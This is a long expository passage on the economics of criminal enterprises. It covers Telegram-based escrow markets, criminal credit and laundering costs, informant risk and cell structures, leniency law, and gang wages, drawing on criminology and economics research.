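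The largest criminal escrow services ran in Chinese on Telegram, an ordinary messaging app, rather than on the darknet. They had names ending in "Guarantee", and their merchants sold stolen data, fake identity documents and money laundering to scam centres in Southeast Asia. According to American Banker's *$12 billion crypto scam market Tudou shuts down*, Huione Guarantee processed over $27 billion and its successor Tudou Guarantee over $12 billion. Reddick's (2026) *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* cites an estimate of at least $24 billion for Xinbi Guarantee by Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency. Each of the three handled more than twice Hydra's total.

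These figures measure money passing through the markets, which is far more than the operators earned. They are also uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine's *OFAC Sanctions Chinese Scam Platform Xinbi Guarantee* reported that TRM Labs, another tracing firm, put Xinbi's total at over $36 billion, about 50% more than Elliptic's figure. Even the lowest estimates show that criminals can get agreements enforced on a very large scale without a court and, to the extent that enforcement relies on deposits, without violence.

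The enforcer then becomes the obvious target. Telegram shut down Huione Guarantee in May 2025, but its owners had prepared by buying 30 percent of Tudou the previous December. Merchants moved to Tudou and its user numbers quickly doubled, according to Security Affairs' *Telegram-based illicit billionaire marketplace Tudou Guarantee stopped transactions*. Tudou stopped transactions on Telegram in January 2026, though its gambling business continued. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops* reported that Elliptic linked the shutdown to British and American sanctions on Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and to an arrest by the Cambodian and Chinese authorities earlier that month.

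Xinbi gained from both closures. Criminals had also begun moving there after the US Treasury acted against Huione's payment company, according to dpa-AFX's *US Sanctions Chinese Cyber Scam Group Targeting Americans*. TRM Labs found that Xinbi's daily inflows nearly doubled between May and December 2025. In January 2026, Elliptic's chief scientist, Tom Robinson, said that Telegram was no longer acting against these markets, so they had no need to leave it (The Hacker News, *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace*, 2026).

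This changed in September 2026, when a US court authorised the seizure of Xinbi's Telegram channels, the Treasury imposed sanctions, and the government took $52.8 million from 52 wallets. The market then appeared to go offline. The money was only about 0.2 percent of what Elliptic thought had passed through Xinbi, but a buyer who leaves a deposit in escrow needs it to still be there when the goods arrive. Elliptic argued that the fear of a freeze at any moment undermines the mechanism these markets depend on. In the earlier arithmetic, a freeze can wipe out the deposit even if the operator is honest.

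A market like this is hard to hide, since thousands of strangers have to be able to find it and know where to send their money. So far, though, criminals have replaced one operator with another fairly easily. Tudou ran for a little over two years before it stopped, and Xinbi for about four. *The Tudou Succession*, published by Flare, a company that sells monitoring of these channels, names three platforms, Tiancheng, Ouyi and Timi, that took over Tudou's trade. Some of Xinbi's merchants will probably move there too.

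## Credit, suppliers, reputation and succession

Escrow only has to hold a deposit until the parcel arrives. An enterprise that wants to grow needs money for much longer, to buy equipment or build up a reserve. A lawful firm would probably borrow some of it, but Reuter thought that illegal enterprises mostly couldn't. In his essay for the National Institute of Justice, he described the lack of outside lenders as possibly the most significant influence on the organisation of illegal markets, because an enterprise that can't borrow has to pay for its growth from its own profits.

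### Why outsiders won't lend

The smuggler with two aircraft has no audited books or usable collateral, and he would also have to borrow in his own name. A company borrows in its own name and still owes the money if its managing director dies. If the smuggler went to prison, the lender would have to find whoever had taken over, possibly a stranger, who could say the debt wasn't his.

Lenders might respond by charging more. Reuter argued that this makes matters worse, because a careful criminal can't prove that he is careful. Suppose half of all bookmakers have a 5 percent chance of arrest during the year of the loan, the other half have a 45 percent chance, and an arrest wipes out the debt. If a lender could tell them apart, he would break even by charging the careful ones about 5 percent interest and the reckless ones about 82 percent. He can't, so he charges everybody 33 percent, which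 would cover his losses if both groups borrowed the same amount.

A careful bookmaker who expects to earn 20 percent on the money turns the loan down. A reckless one takes it because he will repay only if he stays free, and the lender gets back an average of 73 cents on each dollar lent to him. The lender then has to raise his rate to 82 percent, which permanently keeps careful bookmakers from borrowing. Reuter called this moral hazard, though economists now usually call it adverse selection.

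An auditor could solve the problem by certifying which bookmakers were sound, but Reuter thought, in a footnote, that nobody would specialise in auditing criminals. The auditor would have to see where every client's money came from and where it went, so he would be an ideal informant, and his arrest would endanger all his clients at once. He would also need to be well known for lenders to trust his certificates, and the police would then probably hear of him too.

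Something similar happened to Willem Endstra, a Dutch property dealer reputed to be a banker to the underworld, who was shot dead in 2004. *Financing of Organised Crime* (Antonopoulos, Hall and colleagues, 2015) links his death to allegations that he had failed to repay money and had talked to the police.

Investors who take a share of the profits are in a weaker position than lenders, because they depend on the manager's word for how much profit there was. Reuter suggested that bookmaking partners could partly check this if each knew a few of the bettors and saw at the end of the day whether the managing partner had recorded their bets correctly. This may work for a partner who already knows the business, but it doesn't help a stranger with money to invest.

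A criminal can also use the profits of one trade to start another. Reuter thought this gave criminals a strong reason to build conglomerates, since an owner knows his own figures. But he noticed few conglomerates, and suggested this was because each new trade attracts another set of investigators. Money does seem to move between trades in Europe, though. Antonopoulos and colleagues describe a group that imported cocaine into Britain and also made amphetamine and grew cannabis. Some of its members owned hotels and fruit and vegetable shops.

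### Which trades need a lender

Reuter's examples suggest that the lack of credit matters much more in some trades than in others. A heroin importer who might double his capital on one load can move up a level after two or three successful deals, so he hardly needs to borrow. A numbers bank, by contrast, earns modest sums steadily and has to keep a reserve of perhaps six months' gross earnings to cover late payments and unlucky draws.

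If a numbers bank needs a reserve of *k* times its annual earnings and saves a share *s* of them, it can grow by *s*/*k* a year. With *k* = 0.5 and savings of 10 percent (an invented figure), the bank grows by 20 percent a year and takes almost four years to double. A legal lottery that could borrow half of its reserve would grow by 40 percent a year, before paying interest. Lack of credit is therefore a good explanation of why numbers banks stay small, but a poor explanation of why heroin importers do.

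Drug dealers further down the chain, who don't double their money on every deal, often borrow from their suppliers. Reuter and Haaga found this among American dealers in the 1980s. For *Credit and Trust*, Moeller and Sandberg (2015) interviewed 68 dealers in Norwegian prisons, two-thirds of them in the middle of the market. The dealers were generally wary of "fronting" (handing over drugs before the buyer pays), whether they were giving the credit or taking it, but they did it anyway, mainly because it let them turn over their stock faster. A previous relationship was often a condition of credit, but dealers also used credit to create trust. *Price Formation in Illicit Drug Markets*, a conference paper from the same interviews, treats credit and discounts as investments in a relationship.

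A supplier can lend where a banker can't because he knows from earlier orders how quickly the buyer sells. He lends goods for a short time and can refuse the next delivery, the same threat that kept the wholesaler honest in the earlier calculation. These advantages help him tell careful borrowers from reckless ones, but they don't protect him if the police arrest the buyer.

Large cocaine deals combine credit with payment in advance. Antonopoulos and colleagues found that importers often paid half the price before delivery. In a Greek case involving between 1.5 and 3.2 tonnes, the buyers paid $1.35 million before loading, the same again for delivery and transit, and $1.4 million once the cocaine arrived, so they never had to trust the sellers with the whole sum. The 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in southern Italy, could import huge quantities without paying in advance because it had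 built a reputation for paying its debts, at first through contacts from the heroin trade in the 1990s. This is a serious exception to Reuter's claim that credit attaches to individuals, because suppliers evidently trusted the group.

Tobacco smugglers rarely get credit, even though their trade carries lighter penalties. Antonopoulos and colleagues describe start-up capital as perhaps the most critical issue in financing the trade. Suppliers who do give credit give it mostly to importers and wholesalers they have dealt with for years without trouble, and a broker may have to vouch for the buyer. Otherwise, smugglers use savings or profits from a lawful business, or several investors pool their money to bring in one load.

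According to a British investigator, someone who puts up 20 percent of the money for an import expects 20 percent of the cigarettes that get through. The investor can count boxes instead of relying on the smuggler's accounts, and the partnership can end with that shipment. In Czech cases, investors who preferred to stay out of the selling supplied all the capital and took 70 percent of the profits, so they had to rely on someone else's figures.

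Supplier credit and pooled loads can finance stock that the borrower will sell within weeks, but not a numbers bank's reserve or anything else that takes years to earn back its cost. Lack of credit probably limits growth most in trades that need long-term funding, while in drug dealing the limit is more often how much stock one supplier will trust one buyer with.

### Services that lawful firms won't sell

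Illegal enterprises also have trouble buying things that a lawful company would get from a specialist. Harold Pollack, writing on the blog The Incidental Economist after Coase's death in 2013, gives the example of couriers who carry drug money abroad in high-top trainers with hidden compartments full of €500 notes. An ordinary company could order such a shoe from Nike, but a drug organisation has to make its own, which is worse and costs more. Pollack thinks much the same is true of its bookkeeping and security.

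He also cites an estimate by researchers at RAND, an American research institute, that the untaxed price of marijuana might fall by as much as 80 percent if producers could work openly and at industrial scale. A lack of suppliers can account for only part of that gap, because producers working openly would also no longer have to pay people to risk prison.

The trainers are hard to reconcile with the marijuana importers who hired independent pilots, or with Reuter's observation, which Pollack repeats, that heroin may pass through ten separate organisations between the poppy farmer and the street. Reuter thought that illegality discourages criminals both from buying from outsiders and from hiring them. A criminal who buys from outsiders has to spend time finding them, can't easily tell whether the price is fair, and may go to prison if a supplier names him to the police. If he hires the supplier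 instead, he has one more employee who can inform on him.

The two patterns are consistent if what matters is whether any criminal already sells the service. Enough pilots are willing to fly marijuana that an importer can hire one. No reputable accounting firm will knowingly keep his books, so he has to do that himself.

Replacing a supplier can cost less money than keeping one. Antonopoulos and colleagues report that in the Italian cocaine trade, the owner of an import-export company might charge traffickers 30 percent of a load's value to use his company, while setting up such a company cost about €10,000. On 100 kilograms at €40,000 a kilogram, roughly the Italian wholesale price, the owner's share would be €1.2 million. He is presumably charging for his risk and for a trading record that won't surprise customs officers. A trafficker who opens a new route has to send several containers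 of lawful goods first, so the main drawbacks of setting up his own company are the delay and the wasted cargoes.

Illegal cigarette makers can find equipment more easily. Machinery cost as little as £7,000 in one British case and €500,000 in a German one. Machines are readily available from closed factories in Eastern Europe, and the authorities in many countries auction the machines they confiscate from illegal factories instead of destroying them.

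### Names without trademarks

A lawful brewer advertises so that drinkers will ask for its beer in any bar. In most illegal markets, customers are loyal to the person they deal with. A numbers bettor may not know which bank holds his bet, so if his collector moves to another bank, the bettor probably moves too. Money a bank spends on treating bettors well mostly benefits the collector. Reuter concluded that illegal enterprises can compete only for retailers.

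Some enterprises have tried to create brands anyway. Numbers banks in Chicago printed the names of famous rock groups on their betting slips in the 1970s, and for a time some New York heroin sellers reportedly labelled their product. Reuter regarded these as exceptions.

A name is more useful to loan sharks, because it frightens people. A borrower who hears that he is borrowing "Fat Tony's money" is more likely to repay, but he can also give the name to the police. If a loan shark falsely claims to be lending Fat Tony's money and Fat Tony finds out, Fat Tony will conclude that the man is weak and take over the customer.

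Online drug markets have since weakened Reuter's argument. Munksgaard (2023), in *Building a case for trust*, notes that researchers have credited reputation systems, social ties and the sites' administrators with solving the problem of trust in these markets, and uses transaction size to measure trust. Ratings on these sites attach to the seller's account, whoever packs the parcels, so the reputation belongs to the enterprise. Rivals can't easily impersonate the seller as long as he keeps control of his password and encryption keys. But he can lose his ratings if the site closes, and the police can read them as easily as his customers can.

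### One founder's working life

A numbers banker who wants to retire has little to sell, because his equipment accounts for only a small part of his profits and nobody can guarantee that collectors and customers will stay. Some of his staff may also try to take over by force. According to Reuter, the only realistic buyers are the few people who are already as feared and trusted as he is, so such businesses often pass to relatives.

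An enterprise that ends with its founder can grow only as large as he can make it in his career. The numbers bank that grew by 20 percent a year would be about six times its original size after ten years, but only two and a half times if the police arrested the banker after five. Reuter added that the founder may also lose years at the start, because without a lender he has to save up before he can open.

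Reuter also expected owners to stop building their businesses long before they retired. Spending money on customers' goodwill makes less sense for an owner of sixty who can't sell it. He would do better to buy a shop or some flats, which his children can inherit. Reuter thought the risk of a tax investigation was small, since American prosecutors brought no more than 3,500 criminal tax indictments a year in the late 1970s.

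Kruisbergen and colleagues, whom Antonopoulos and colleagues quote, reviewed 150 Dutch organised crime cases and almost never found a shared business reserve. Investments and profits belonged to individuals. Exceptions include the *obshchak*, a common fund to which members of some Russian and Baltic criminal organisations must contribute.

Prison doesn't always end a criminal career. High-level cocaine traffickers sometimes kept their businesses going from their cells through relatives. One British trafficker, released after six years, started again by buying cocaine on credit from an old associate, at first at a higher price. His reputation had survived without a business to support it, much as Reuter would have predicted.

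### The cost of spending the money

The founder of a criminal enterprise who wants to leave property to his children has to explain where the money came from. Laundering, or making criminal income look lawful, costs a small dealer almost nothing because he can spend his earnings in cash. Antonopoulos and colleagues found that retail cocaine dealers mostly used their profits for living expenses, luxuries, gambling and new stock, while importers and wholesalers also invested in property and companies.

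The best documented prices cover only the first stage, collecting and carrying the cash. In the tobacco trade, couriers and collectors charged 0.5 percent of the amount in Britain, 1 to 2 percent in the Czech Republic, 3 to 5 percent in Germany and 10 percent in Belgium. Antonopoulos and colleagues based these figures on a limited number of cases and couldn't explain the differences. Moving the money into a house or company costs more because it also means paying lawyers and front men.

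Collectors take a percentage of revenue, which can be a much larger percentage of profit. A wholesaler who makes €20 profit on every €100 he receives would lose half his profit at the Belgian rate and 2.5 percent of it at the British rate.

Even if laundering costs the same per euro at any scale, large enterprises are at a disadvantage because they have to launder a larger share of what they earn. If it costs 10 percent in all, a dealer who makes €60,000 a year and spends €50,000 of it in cash pays €1,000 to launder the rest, or under 2 percent of his income. An importer who makes €5 million and spends €200,000 in cash pays €480,000, or nearly 10 percent. At higher incomes that percentage hardly rises, and it may fall if the importer buys a restaurant or a hotel and mixes his cash with its takings.

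## Informants and the cost of each added member

The couriers and front men who launder money also learn something about whose money it is, as does almost anyone else who works for a criminal enterprise. In his essay for the National Institute of Justice, Reuter described employees as a major threat to the owner, because nobody else knows as much about his crimes. They can tell the police about past deals, and also when and where to catch him with the goods at a future one.

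The police go easier on minor figures who help them catch bigger ones, so a clerk can go free by informing on the owner, but the owner can't do the same by informing on the clerk. Employees therefore have less reason to fear that the owner will inform on them than that a colleague will, especially one of lower rank.

### What silence costs

One precaution is to let few employees know who the owner is. A heroin wholesaler in Reuter's account uses agents to recruit the people who dilute his heroin, and those recruits may never learn his real name. Someone who has to know more might go to the same café every Thursday evening to hear about a deal taking place that night. Even in bookmaking, where penalties were light, people who had worked together for years sometimes didn't know each other's names.

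Splitting workers into small groups at scattered sites makes the work less efficient, because the groups can't share equipment or divide up tasks as finely as one large group, and each site needs supervision. An owner who lets only a few managers report to him also limits how many people he can direct. But he may have to split up his staff even if he isn't worried about being informed on himself. Workers want more pay when more people can inform on them, so he has to pay twenty people in one room more than he would pay the same twenty in four separate rooms.

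Another precaution is to pay people well and require them to work for nobody else, so that they lose their whole income if the owner goes to prison. If twenty clerks could earn $200 a week elsewhere and the owner pays them $300, the extra pay costs him $104,000 a year. This precaution also works better before an arrest than after one, because a clerk facing ten years in prison has already lost the wage.

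Threats and family ties can keep an owner's staff quiet as well as honest, but they also mean he has to pay more and has fewer people to choose from. Reuter thought an owner who split up his staff needed to treat as family only the few subordinates who dealt with him directly.

Buying services from outsiders doesn't remove the risk of informants. An arrested employee can inform on only his employer, while an independent pilot can inform on several customers. But the employee sees the owner regularly and knows more about him.

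### Ten members and a hundred

Suppose each member of a group has a 2 percent chance each year of exposing it, whether by informing, talking carelessly or leading the police to the others. If these chances are independent, a group of *n* members avoids exposure for a year with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 82 percent for ten members and 13 percent for a hundred.

If each member independently has a 2 percent chance of exposing the group in a given year, and exposure would cost the group $10 million, an eleventh member adds 0.82 × 0.02 × $10 million, or about $160,000 a year, to its expected loss. The 0.82 is the chance that none of the other ten exposes the group that year, since he makes a difference only in that case. He is worth adding only if he brings in at least $160,000 a year on top of his wages.

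By the same formula, the 101st member adds only about $27,000, because someone has probably already exposed a group of a hundred. If the stake stayed at $10 million, a large group would therefore have little reason to stop growing. But a group that grew tenfold would probably have more to lose, so the last column of the table assumes that each member adds $1 million to the stake.

| Members | Chance of surviving the year | Expected loss added by one more member, $10 million at stake | Expected amount kept, $1 million at stake per member |
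|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | $163,000 | $8.2 million |
| 25 | 60% | $121,000 | $15.1 million |
| 50 | 36% | $73,000 | $18.2 million |
| 100 | 13% | $27,000 | $13.3 million |

On this assumption the group does best with about fifty members. The best size is roughly one divided by the yearly risk per member, so at a risk of 4 percent it would be about twenty-five.

The 2 percent figure is invented, and several assumptions are unrealistic. Members don't all carry the same risk, since the police can search a street seller on any day but may never notice a bookkeeper. A group with an informant may also lose one shipment rather than everything.

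The formula's least realistic assumption is probably that members' risks are independent. One tapped telephone can expose six people, and members who grew up together may all keep quiet. If risks tend to coincide, a large group survives more often than the formula implies. If the only danger is one telephone that everybody uses, a hundred members are as safe as ten. But the risk per member could also rise with size, because the owner knows his latest recruits less well and the police take more interest in a large group.

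The formula also assumes that any member can expose all the others. Suppose instead that the hundred members work in ten separate cells, each with ten people and $1 million at stake, and know only the people in their own cell. The expected loss falls from $8.7 million to $1.8 million a year.

Someone still has to connect the cells. If each cell has a leader who knows the boss, and every leader names him when the police break up the cell, the boss has the same 13 percent chance of getting through the year as before. If only half of them name him, his chance rises to 38 percent. The boss benefits from cells only if some of their leaders keep quiet, but he can now use his money, threats and family ties to keep ten people quiet instead of a hundred.

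### Who should know whom

Cells also have the drawback that people who know nothing about each other can't hold each other to a promise. The economists Baccara and Bar-Isaac analysed this problem in *How to Organize Crime*, which they drafted in 2006 and published in final form in 2008.

In the draft's model, each member has some information about himself, such as his identity, his whereabouts or incriminating evidence, and decides whom to give it to. Anyone who has the information can punish him. The members then decide in each round whether to work. Working costs a member *c* and gives every member, himself included, a benefit of λ. Because *c* is larger than λ, each member is tempted to shirk, although they are all better off if everyone works.

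In a group of ten with λ = 1 and *c* = 5, each member makes 5 a round if everyone works. A shirker gains an extra 4 today, but if the others then stop working, he loses 5 in every later round. He therefore works as long as he puts a weight of at least 4/9, or 0.44, on the next round. If somebody holds his information and can also impose a punishment of 3 in every round, he would lose 8 a round, and a weight of 0.33 is enough. Sharing information therefore matters only when members' weight on the next round is between 0.33 and 0.44, since they would work anyway above that range and shirk despite the punishment below it.

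In the model, if the police catch the person who holds the information, they also catch everyone he knows about, everyone those people know about, and so on. Members don't decide whether to inform, because the police learn whatever an arrested member knows.

A second person who holds the same information adds risk but no extra punishment, so no member should confide in more than one other. Bob's confiding in Ann does harm only if the police catch Ann and wouldn't have caught Bob anyway. The best person to confide in is therefore the one the police are least likely to catch, and the members who lose least by confiding are those the police will probably catch anyway.

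When all members run about the same risk, they do best in pairs, with each holding the other's information, unless sharing it does more harm than the extra work is worth. When the risks differ widely, it is best for the members in most danger to confide in the safest one or two, which produces a hierarchy, though members at moderate risk may still do better in pairs.

Baccara and Bar-Isaac illustrate this with four members. A and B each have a 25 percent chance of arrest and hold each other's information. If C confides in either of them, he is exposed whenever the police catch A or B, a chance of 7/16, or about 44 percent. If he confides in D, only D's arrest can expose him. C and D should therefore form their own pair if each has less than a 44 percent chance of arrest, and otherwise confide in A or B.

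In the model, if watching all members equally won't stop them from sharing information, the police do better to ignore one member completely and divide their effort among the rest. The others then confide in the unwatched member. Since no one holds information about him, he has no reason to work, and the group loses his contribution.

The results also change if the police look for crimes rather than people, so that a member's risk rises with how much he does. The best structure can then be a boss who holds everyone's information and commits no crimes himself. In the four-member example, this arrangement is worth 3 to the group, compared with 0.5 for two pairs. It resembles the leading theory of the Sicilian Mafia in the early 1990s, in which a small group at the top, the Cupola, knew a great deal but rarely took part in crimes directly.

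The result for pairs suggests that size is not dangerous in itself. In a group organised in pairs, each member depends on the silence of one colleague, whether the group has four members or a thousand. But the model assumes that members contribute separately, with no need for coordination. Smugglers have to pass goods and money from one pair to the next, and at each handover somebody learns a face or a telephone number.

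### Before and after an arrest

Members of a criminal group work better when they share information, but arrests do less damage when they withhold it. Criminologists call this conflict the efficiency-security trade-off. Morselli, Giguère and Petit described it in 2007 in *The Efficiency/Security Trade-off in Criminal Networks*. Researchers have often illustrated it by contrasting drug traffickers, who must keep talking to each other to deliver regularly, with terrorists, who can wait a long time before they act. According to Manzi and Calderoni's *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, later evidence doesn't consistently support such a sharp division.

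The trade-off is hard to study in a real network because the police usually stop watching once they have arrested the important people. Berlusconi (2021), in *Come at the king, you best not miss*, found an exception in Operation Cicala, an Italian investigation of a network that brought cocaine and hashish from Spain. In June 2009 one police team arrested a central trafficker (N3 in the study) because of a misunderstanding with another team, which kept listening to the rest of the network for a year.

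N3 had more direct contacts than anyone else in the network, and his transport company's lorries often carried the drugs. In the roughly seven months before his arrest, the network organised ten consignments, and the police seized about half of them. In the six and a half months after it, the network organised only one, of 6.8 kilograms of cocaine. It organised three more in the first half of 2010, after switching from lorries to cars.

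The average member had 4.6 contacts before the arrest and 3.2 just after it, and by the last phase messages were more likely to go through intermediaries. One trafficker who belonged to the same 'Ndrangheta family as N3 stopped speaking directly to some of the buyers in Calabria and sent messages through a colleague there instead.

These changes fit the trade-off, but Berlusconi was cautious about the cause. The seizures had also cost the network money, and the number of calls had begun to fall in May, a month before the arrest. Only 27 of the 63 people in the first phase were still present in the second, and wiretaps may have missed some of the newcomers. The members had also suspected from the start that the police were listening, and they used code words, though not always well.

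Manzi and Calderoni's own 2026 study is a simulation, which let them subject different kinds of group to identical raids. They based it on a cocaine business run by a clan of the Camorra, the Naples mafia. Each simulated group starts with 44 members and operates for up to five years. "Secure" groups hold smaller stocks, recruit people they trust and wait for better conditions before buying. "Efficient" groups buy more, choose people for their skill and attract more police attention, with a 90 percent chance each month of losing a member to a routine arrest, compared with 10 percent for secure groups.

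Despite those arrests, about 85 percent of efficient groups lasted five years when there were no large raids, compared with fewer than half of secure groups. When a single raid removed a tenth of every group's members after two years, 49 percent of efficient groups and 17 percent of secure ones survived to the end. Secure groups survived more often only when the raid removed 60 percent of members, and then by 12 percent to 10. Lack of money was the immediate cause of about 97 percent of collapses, though arrests had often led to it.

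Manzi and Calderoni then subjected efficient groups to more frequent, earlier and larger raids, on the theory that these groups are more visible. Secure groups now survived more often at every size of raid except the smallest. This result depends heavily on how much extra attention the researchers assumed efficient groups would attract, and they had little evidence for choosing the amount.

That result also comes from the middle of the simulation's scale, which runs from efficient to secretive. At the most efficient setting, about a fifth of groups collapsed under intensive enforcement, while more than 95 percent collapsed at the most secretive settings. The simulation therefore offers only limited support for the view that secrecy is the best way to survive heavy policing. Its raids also pick members at random, so it can't show how much damage one well-informed witness would do.

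### Do larger drug operations run higher risks?

All of these arguments assume that a larger organisation is a more dangerous place to work. Bouchard and Ouellet (2011) tested this assumption in *Is Small Beautiful?* with 112 male inmates who had dealt drugs in the three years before they went to prison. Their statistical model estimated how a dealer's circumstances affected the time until his arrest.

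The size of a dealer's organisation made no difference to how long he went without being caught, but dealers with larger core criminal networks lasted longer. Cocaine dealers ran a greater risk than cannabis dealers, and dealers who used hard drugs were caught sooner than those who did not.

This is evidence against the simple version of the exposure calculation, in which every new member endangers all the others. It fits better with segmentation. A dealer in an organisation of sixty may be known to only five of its members, and his risk would then depend on those five. But the people in his core network presumably know more about him than anyone else, and having more of them seems to have helped. They may warn him of police activity, or give him enough trusted customers that he needn't deal with strangers. Dealers who had avoided arrest for longer may also have had more time to make contacts.

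Every dealer in the sample went to prison, so the study compares early arrests with later ones and leaves out dealers whom the police never caught. A sample of 112 men may also be too small to detect a modest effect of size. And the study measures how long a dealer lasted, which may differ from how long his organisation did, since an owner can lose ten street sellers a year and stay in business.

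### Lighter sentences for witnesses

Governments can raise the risk that each member poses by offering leniency, a lighter penalty for offenders who give evidence against accomplices. Economists first developed the theory of leniency for price-fixing companies, which are usually equals. Criminal organisations often have a boss who can punish disloyalty, and Piccolo and Immordino show in *Organised Crime, Insider Information and Optimal Leniency* that this can make a generous offer counterproductive.

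In the model, a boss hires a subordinate to commit a crime, and the subordinate learns something that could help convict the boss. If the subordinate stays loyal, he serves his full sentence and the boss goes free. If he talks, the court waives part of his sentence, but the boss will take revenge unless the evidence convicts the boss.

Suppose the full sentence is ten years and the subordinate thinks the boss's revenge would be as bad as twelve years in prison. If the court waives five years, he talks only when his evidence has at least a 58 percent chance of convicting the boss. If it waives all ten, he needs only a 17 percent chance, so the police hear from many more subordinates.

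But the subordinate also considers the offer before he agrees to commit the crime. Suppose he doesn't yet know how good his evidence will be, and every chance of conviction from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Raising the amnesty from five years to ten increases the boss's overall chance of conviction from 33 to 49 percent. It also reduces the subordinate's expected punishment, including revenge, from about 9 years to 5.8, so he will do the job for less money.

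If the boss faces twenty years, and a year in prison is equally bad for both men, these two effects cancel out. The best amnesty lies in between, at seven and a half years. A subordinate whose evidence has a 30 percent chance of convicting the boss then keeps quiet, although the police could have used that evidence. In Piccolo and Immordino's model, too, the best law excludes some useful witnesses, and the amnesty should be larger when the boss faces a heavier sentence.

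Protecting witnesses can achieve the same thing with a smaller sentence reduction. If protection halved the harm the subordinate expected from revenge, waiving five years would persuade him to talk in every case that had previously required waiving ten. Piccolo and Immordino conclude that it is better to have no leniency programme where the organisation's power to retaliate is too great.

Since 1991, Italian law has offered former mafiosi amnesties, protection and money for their cooperation. The aim was to break *omertà*, the mafia's code of silence, according to *Accomplice-Witnesses, Organized Crime and Corruption* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues). *Accomplice Witnesses and Organized Crime* (Piccolo, Immordino and colleagues) compares Italian data from before and after the law. It reports that the law appeared to have deterred crime and helped prosecutors, and that its effect depended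 on how efficient the courts were.

Timing alone can't show how much the law achieved, because the state also cracked down on the Sicilian Mafia after the Mafia murdered the judges Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino in 1992. The number of informants isn't a good measure of success either. In an earlier version of their research, Acconcia and colleagues predicted that more informants would go with a lower conviction rate, and they found the available evidence consistent with their predictions.

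Criminals can also respond to leniency by reorganising. *Optimal Leniency and the Organization Design of Group Delinquency* (Immordino, Piccolo and Roberti, 2018) compares a partnership, whose members know a lot about each other, with a hierarchy, in which the subordinate knows less about the boss. In their model, very loyal criminals always choose a hierarchy, because the subordinate won't talk and the boss keeps more of the profit. Partnerships appear only when loyalty is moderate.

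The best law then depends on how much subordinates know. If they know a lot, the government should offer a large amnesty to break up hierarchies, even though more partnerships will form. If they know little, a large amnesty wins few convictions of bosses, and a smaller one aimed at partnerships works better. Immordino and colleagues suggest this may help explain why the Sicilian Mafia has declined while less centralised groups such as the Camorra have become more prominent.

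## Recruitment, wages and skill in criminal labour markets

A criminal boss may want loyal subordinates who know little about him. Advertising openly would attract undercover police, so he mostly hires people he knows or people recommended by someone he trusts.

Checking references is also awkward. The best people to ask about a getaway driver's reliability are the driver's former accomplices, but a burglar who asks them reveals that he is planning a job. Gambetta noted in *Codes of the Underworld* that time in prison can serve as a credential, because an undercover officer is unlikely to have served any. However, a candidate who has been in prison is already known to the police.

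### A thin market

As an invented example, suppose a criminal lives in a city of 500,000 adults, where one in twenty would consider illegal work and he or someone he trusts knows one in a hundred of those. If he needs a lookout, he has about 250 candidates. If he needs a chemist, and one adult in a thousand has the training, 25 of the city's 500 chemists would consider the job. He would have more than a three in four chance of not knowing any of them, even through someone he trusts. An employer can therefore have plenty of candidates for unskilled work and still be unable to find a chemist. The odds are better where an illegal trade is well established and its chemists already know its traffickers.

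Specialists also want more money for the same risk. Suppose a job carries a 20 percent chance each year of a one-year prison sentence, and people would pay $40,000 to avoid a year in prison, on top of the wages they would lose. A warehouse worker who earns $30,000 then needs an extra $14,000 a year to take the job. A pharmacist who earns $120,000 would also lose her licence if imprisoned, which might be worth $500,000 in later earnings, so she needs an extra $132,000. A fourteen-year-old too young to prosecute needs nothing extra for the risk of prison.

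### Pay in a Chicago gang

The best evidence on criminal wages comes from the financial records of a Chicago gang that sold crack cocaine. The gang's leader kept the records to help him run the business, and the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh obtained four years of them. *An Economic Analysis of a Drug-Selling Gang's Finances* (Levitt and Venkatesh, 2000) combines these records with Venkatesh's fieldwork among the gang's members.

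The gang's leader earned between about $50,000 and $130,000 a year. He had three officers under him, and below them several dozen foot soldiers sold on the street for roughly the minimum wage or less. Average pay across the gang was somewhat above what members could have earned lawfully, but much of the difference came from the leader's income.

Over four years, a member could expect about six arrests and two non-fatal injuries. The death rate was roughly 7 percent a year, so about one in four of those who stayed for the whole period would have died. Levitt and Venkatesh concluded that the small wage premium fell far short of compensating for these risks, and that the main economic attraction was the prospect of promotion. Economists call this a tournament, because people accept low pay for a chance at a large prize.

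As a rough calculation, suppose one foot soldier in fifty becomes leader, and the leader's job pays $90,000 a year more than a foot soldier's and lasts three years. A foot soldier's chance of promotion is then worth $5,400, or $1,350 for each of the four years he might wait. That is very little for a one-in-four risk of death. If he believes his chance is one in ten, he would value it at $27,000, so over-optimism may explain part of his decision to join. Levitt and Venkatesh doubted that economic factors alone could explain why people joined.

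The tournament also helps an employer who can't check references, because he can watch a foot soldier for years before trusting him with the money. But many of the foot soldiers he watches will be dead or in prison by the time he needs an officer.

These are the accounts of one gang, and the leader's books couldn't show what his sellers kept for themselves. *Living on the Edge* (Carvalho and Soares, 2016) analysed a survey of drug gang members in Rio de Janeiro's favelas and found some similar patterns. Young people from poorer families and those with no religion were more likely to join, and those who had had problems at school joined earlier. Pay rose with experience and involvement in violence but did not depend on education. About a fifth of the sample died within two years, an even higher rate than in Chicago.

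The Chicago wage is a poor guide to what street dealers earn elsewhere. In Managua, Nicaragua, people involved in the drug trade earned much more than the median local wage. The trade there was less centralised than in Chicago, dealing was more of a specialist occupation, and the local labour market was different.

### Replacing losses in Mexico

An organisation that loses members this quickly has to keep recruiting. *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico* (Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope, 2023) uses this fact to estimate how many people work for Mexico's cartels, which nobody had systematically counted. The estimate is based partly on the cartels' losses to killings and arrests.

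Their model has one equation for each of 150 cartels. If *Cᵢ* is the membership of cartel *i* and *C* is the membership of all of them together, then

change in *Cᵢ* = ρ*Cᵢ* − η*Cᵢ*/*C* − θ*Cᵢ* Σ *Sᵢⱼ Cⱼ* − ω*Cᵢ*²

The first term is recruitment, which grows in proportion to the cartel's size. The second is arrests, and the third is deaths in fights with every other cartel *j*, where *Sᵢⱼ* is larger if the two are rivals in many states and smaller if cartel *i* has many allies. The last term is people who drop out as a cartel becomes too big to hold together.

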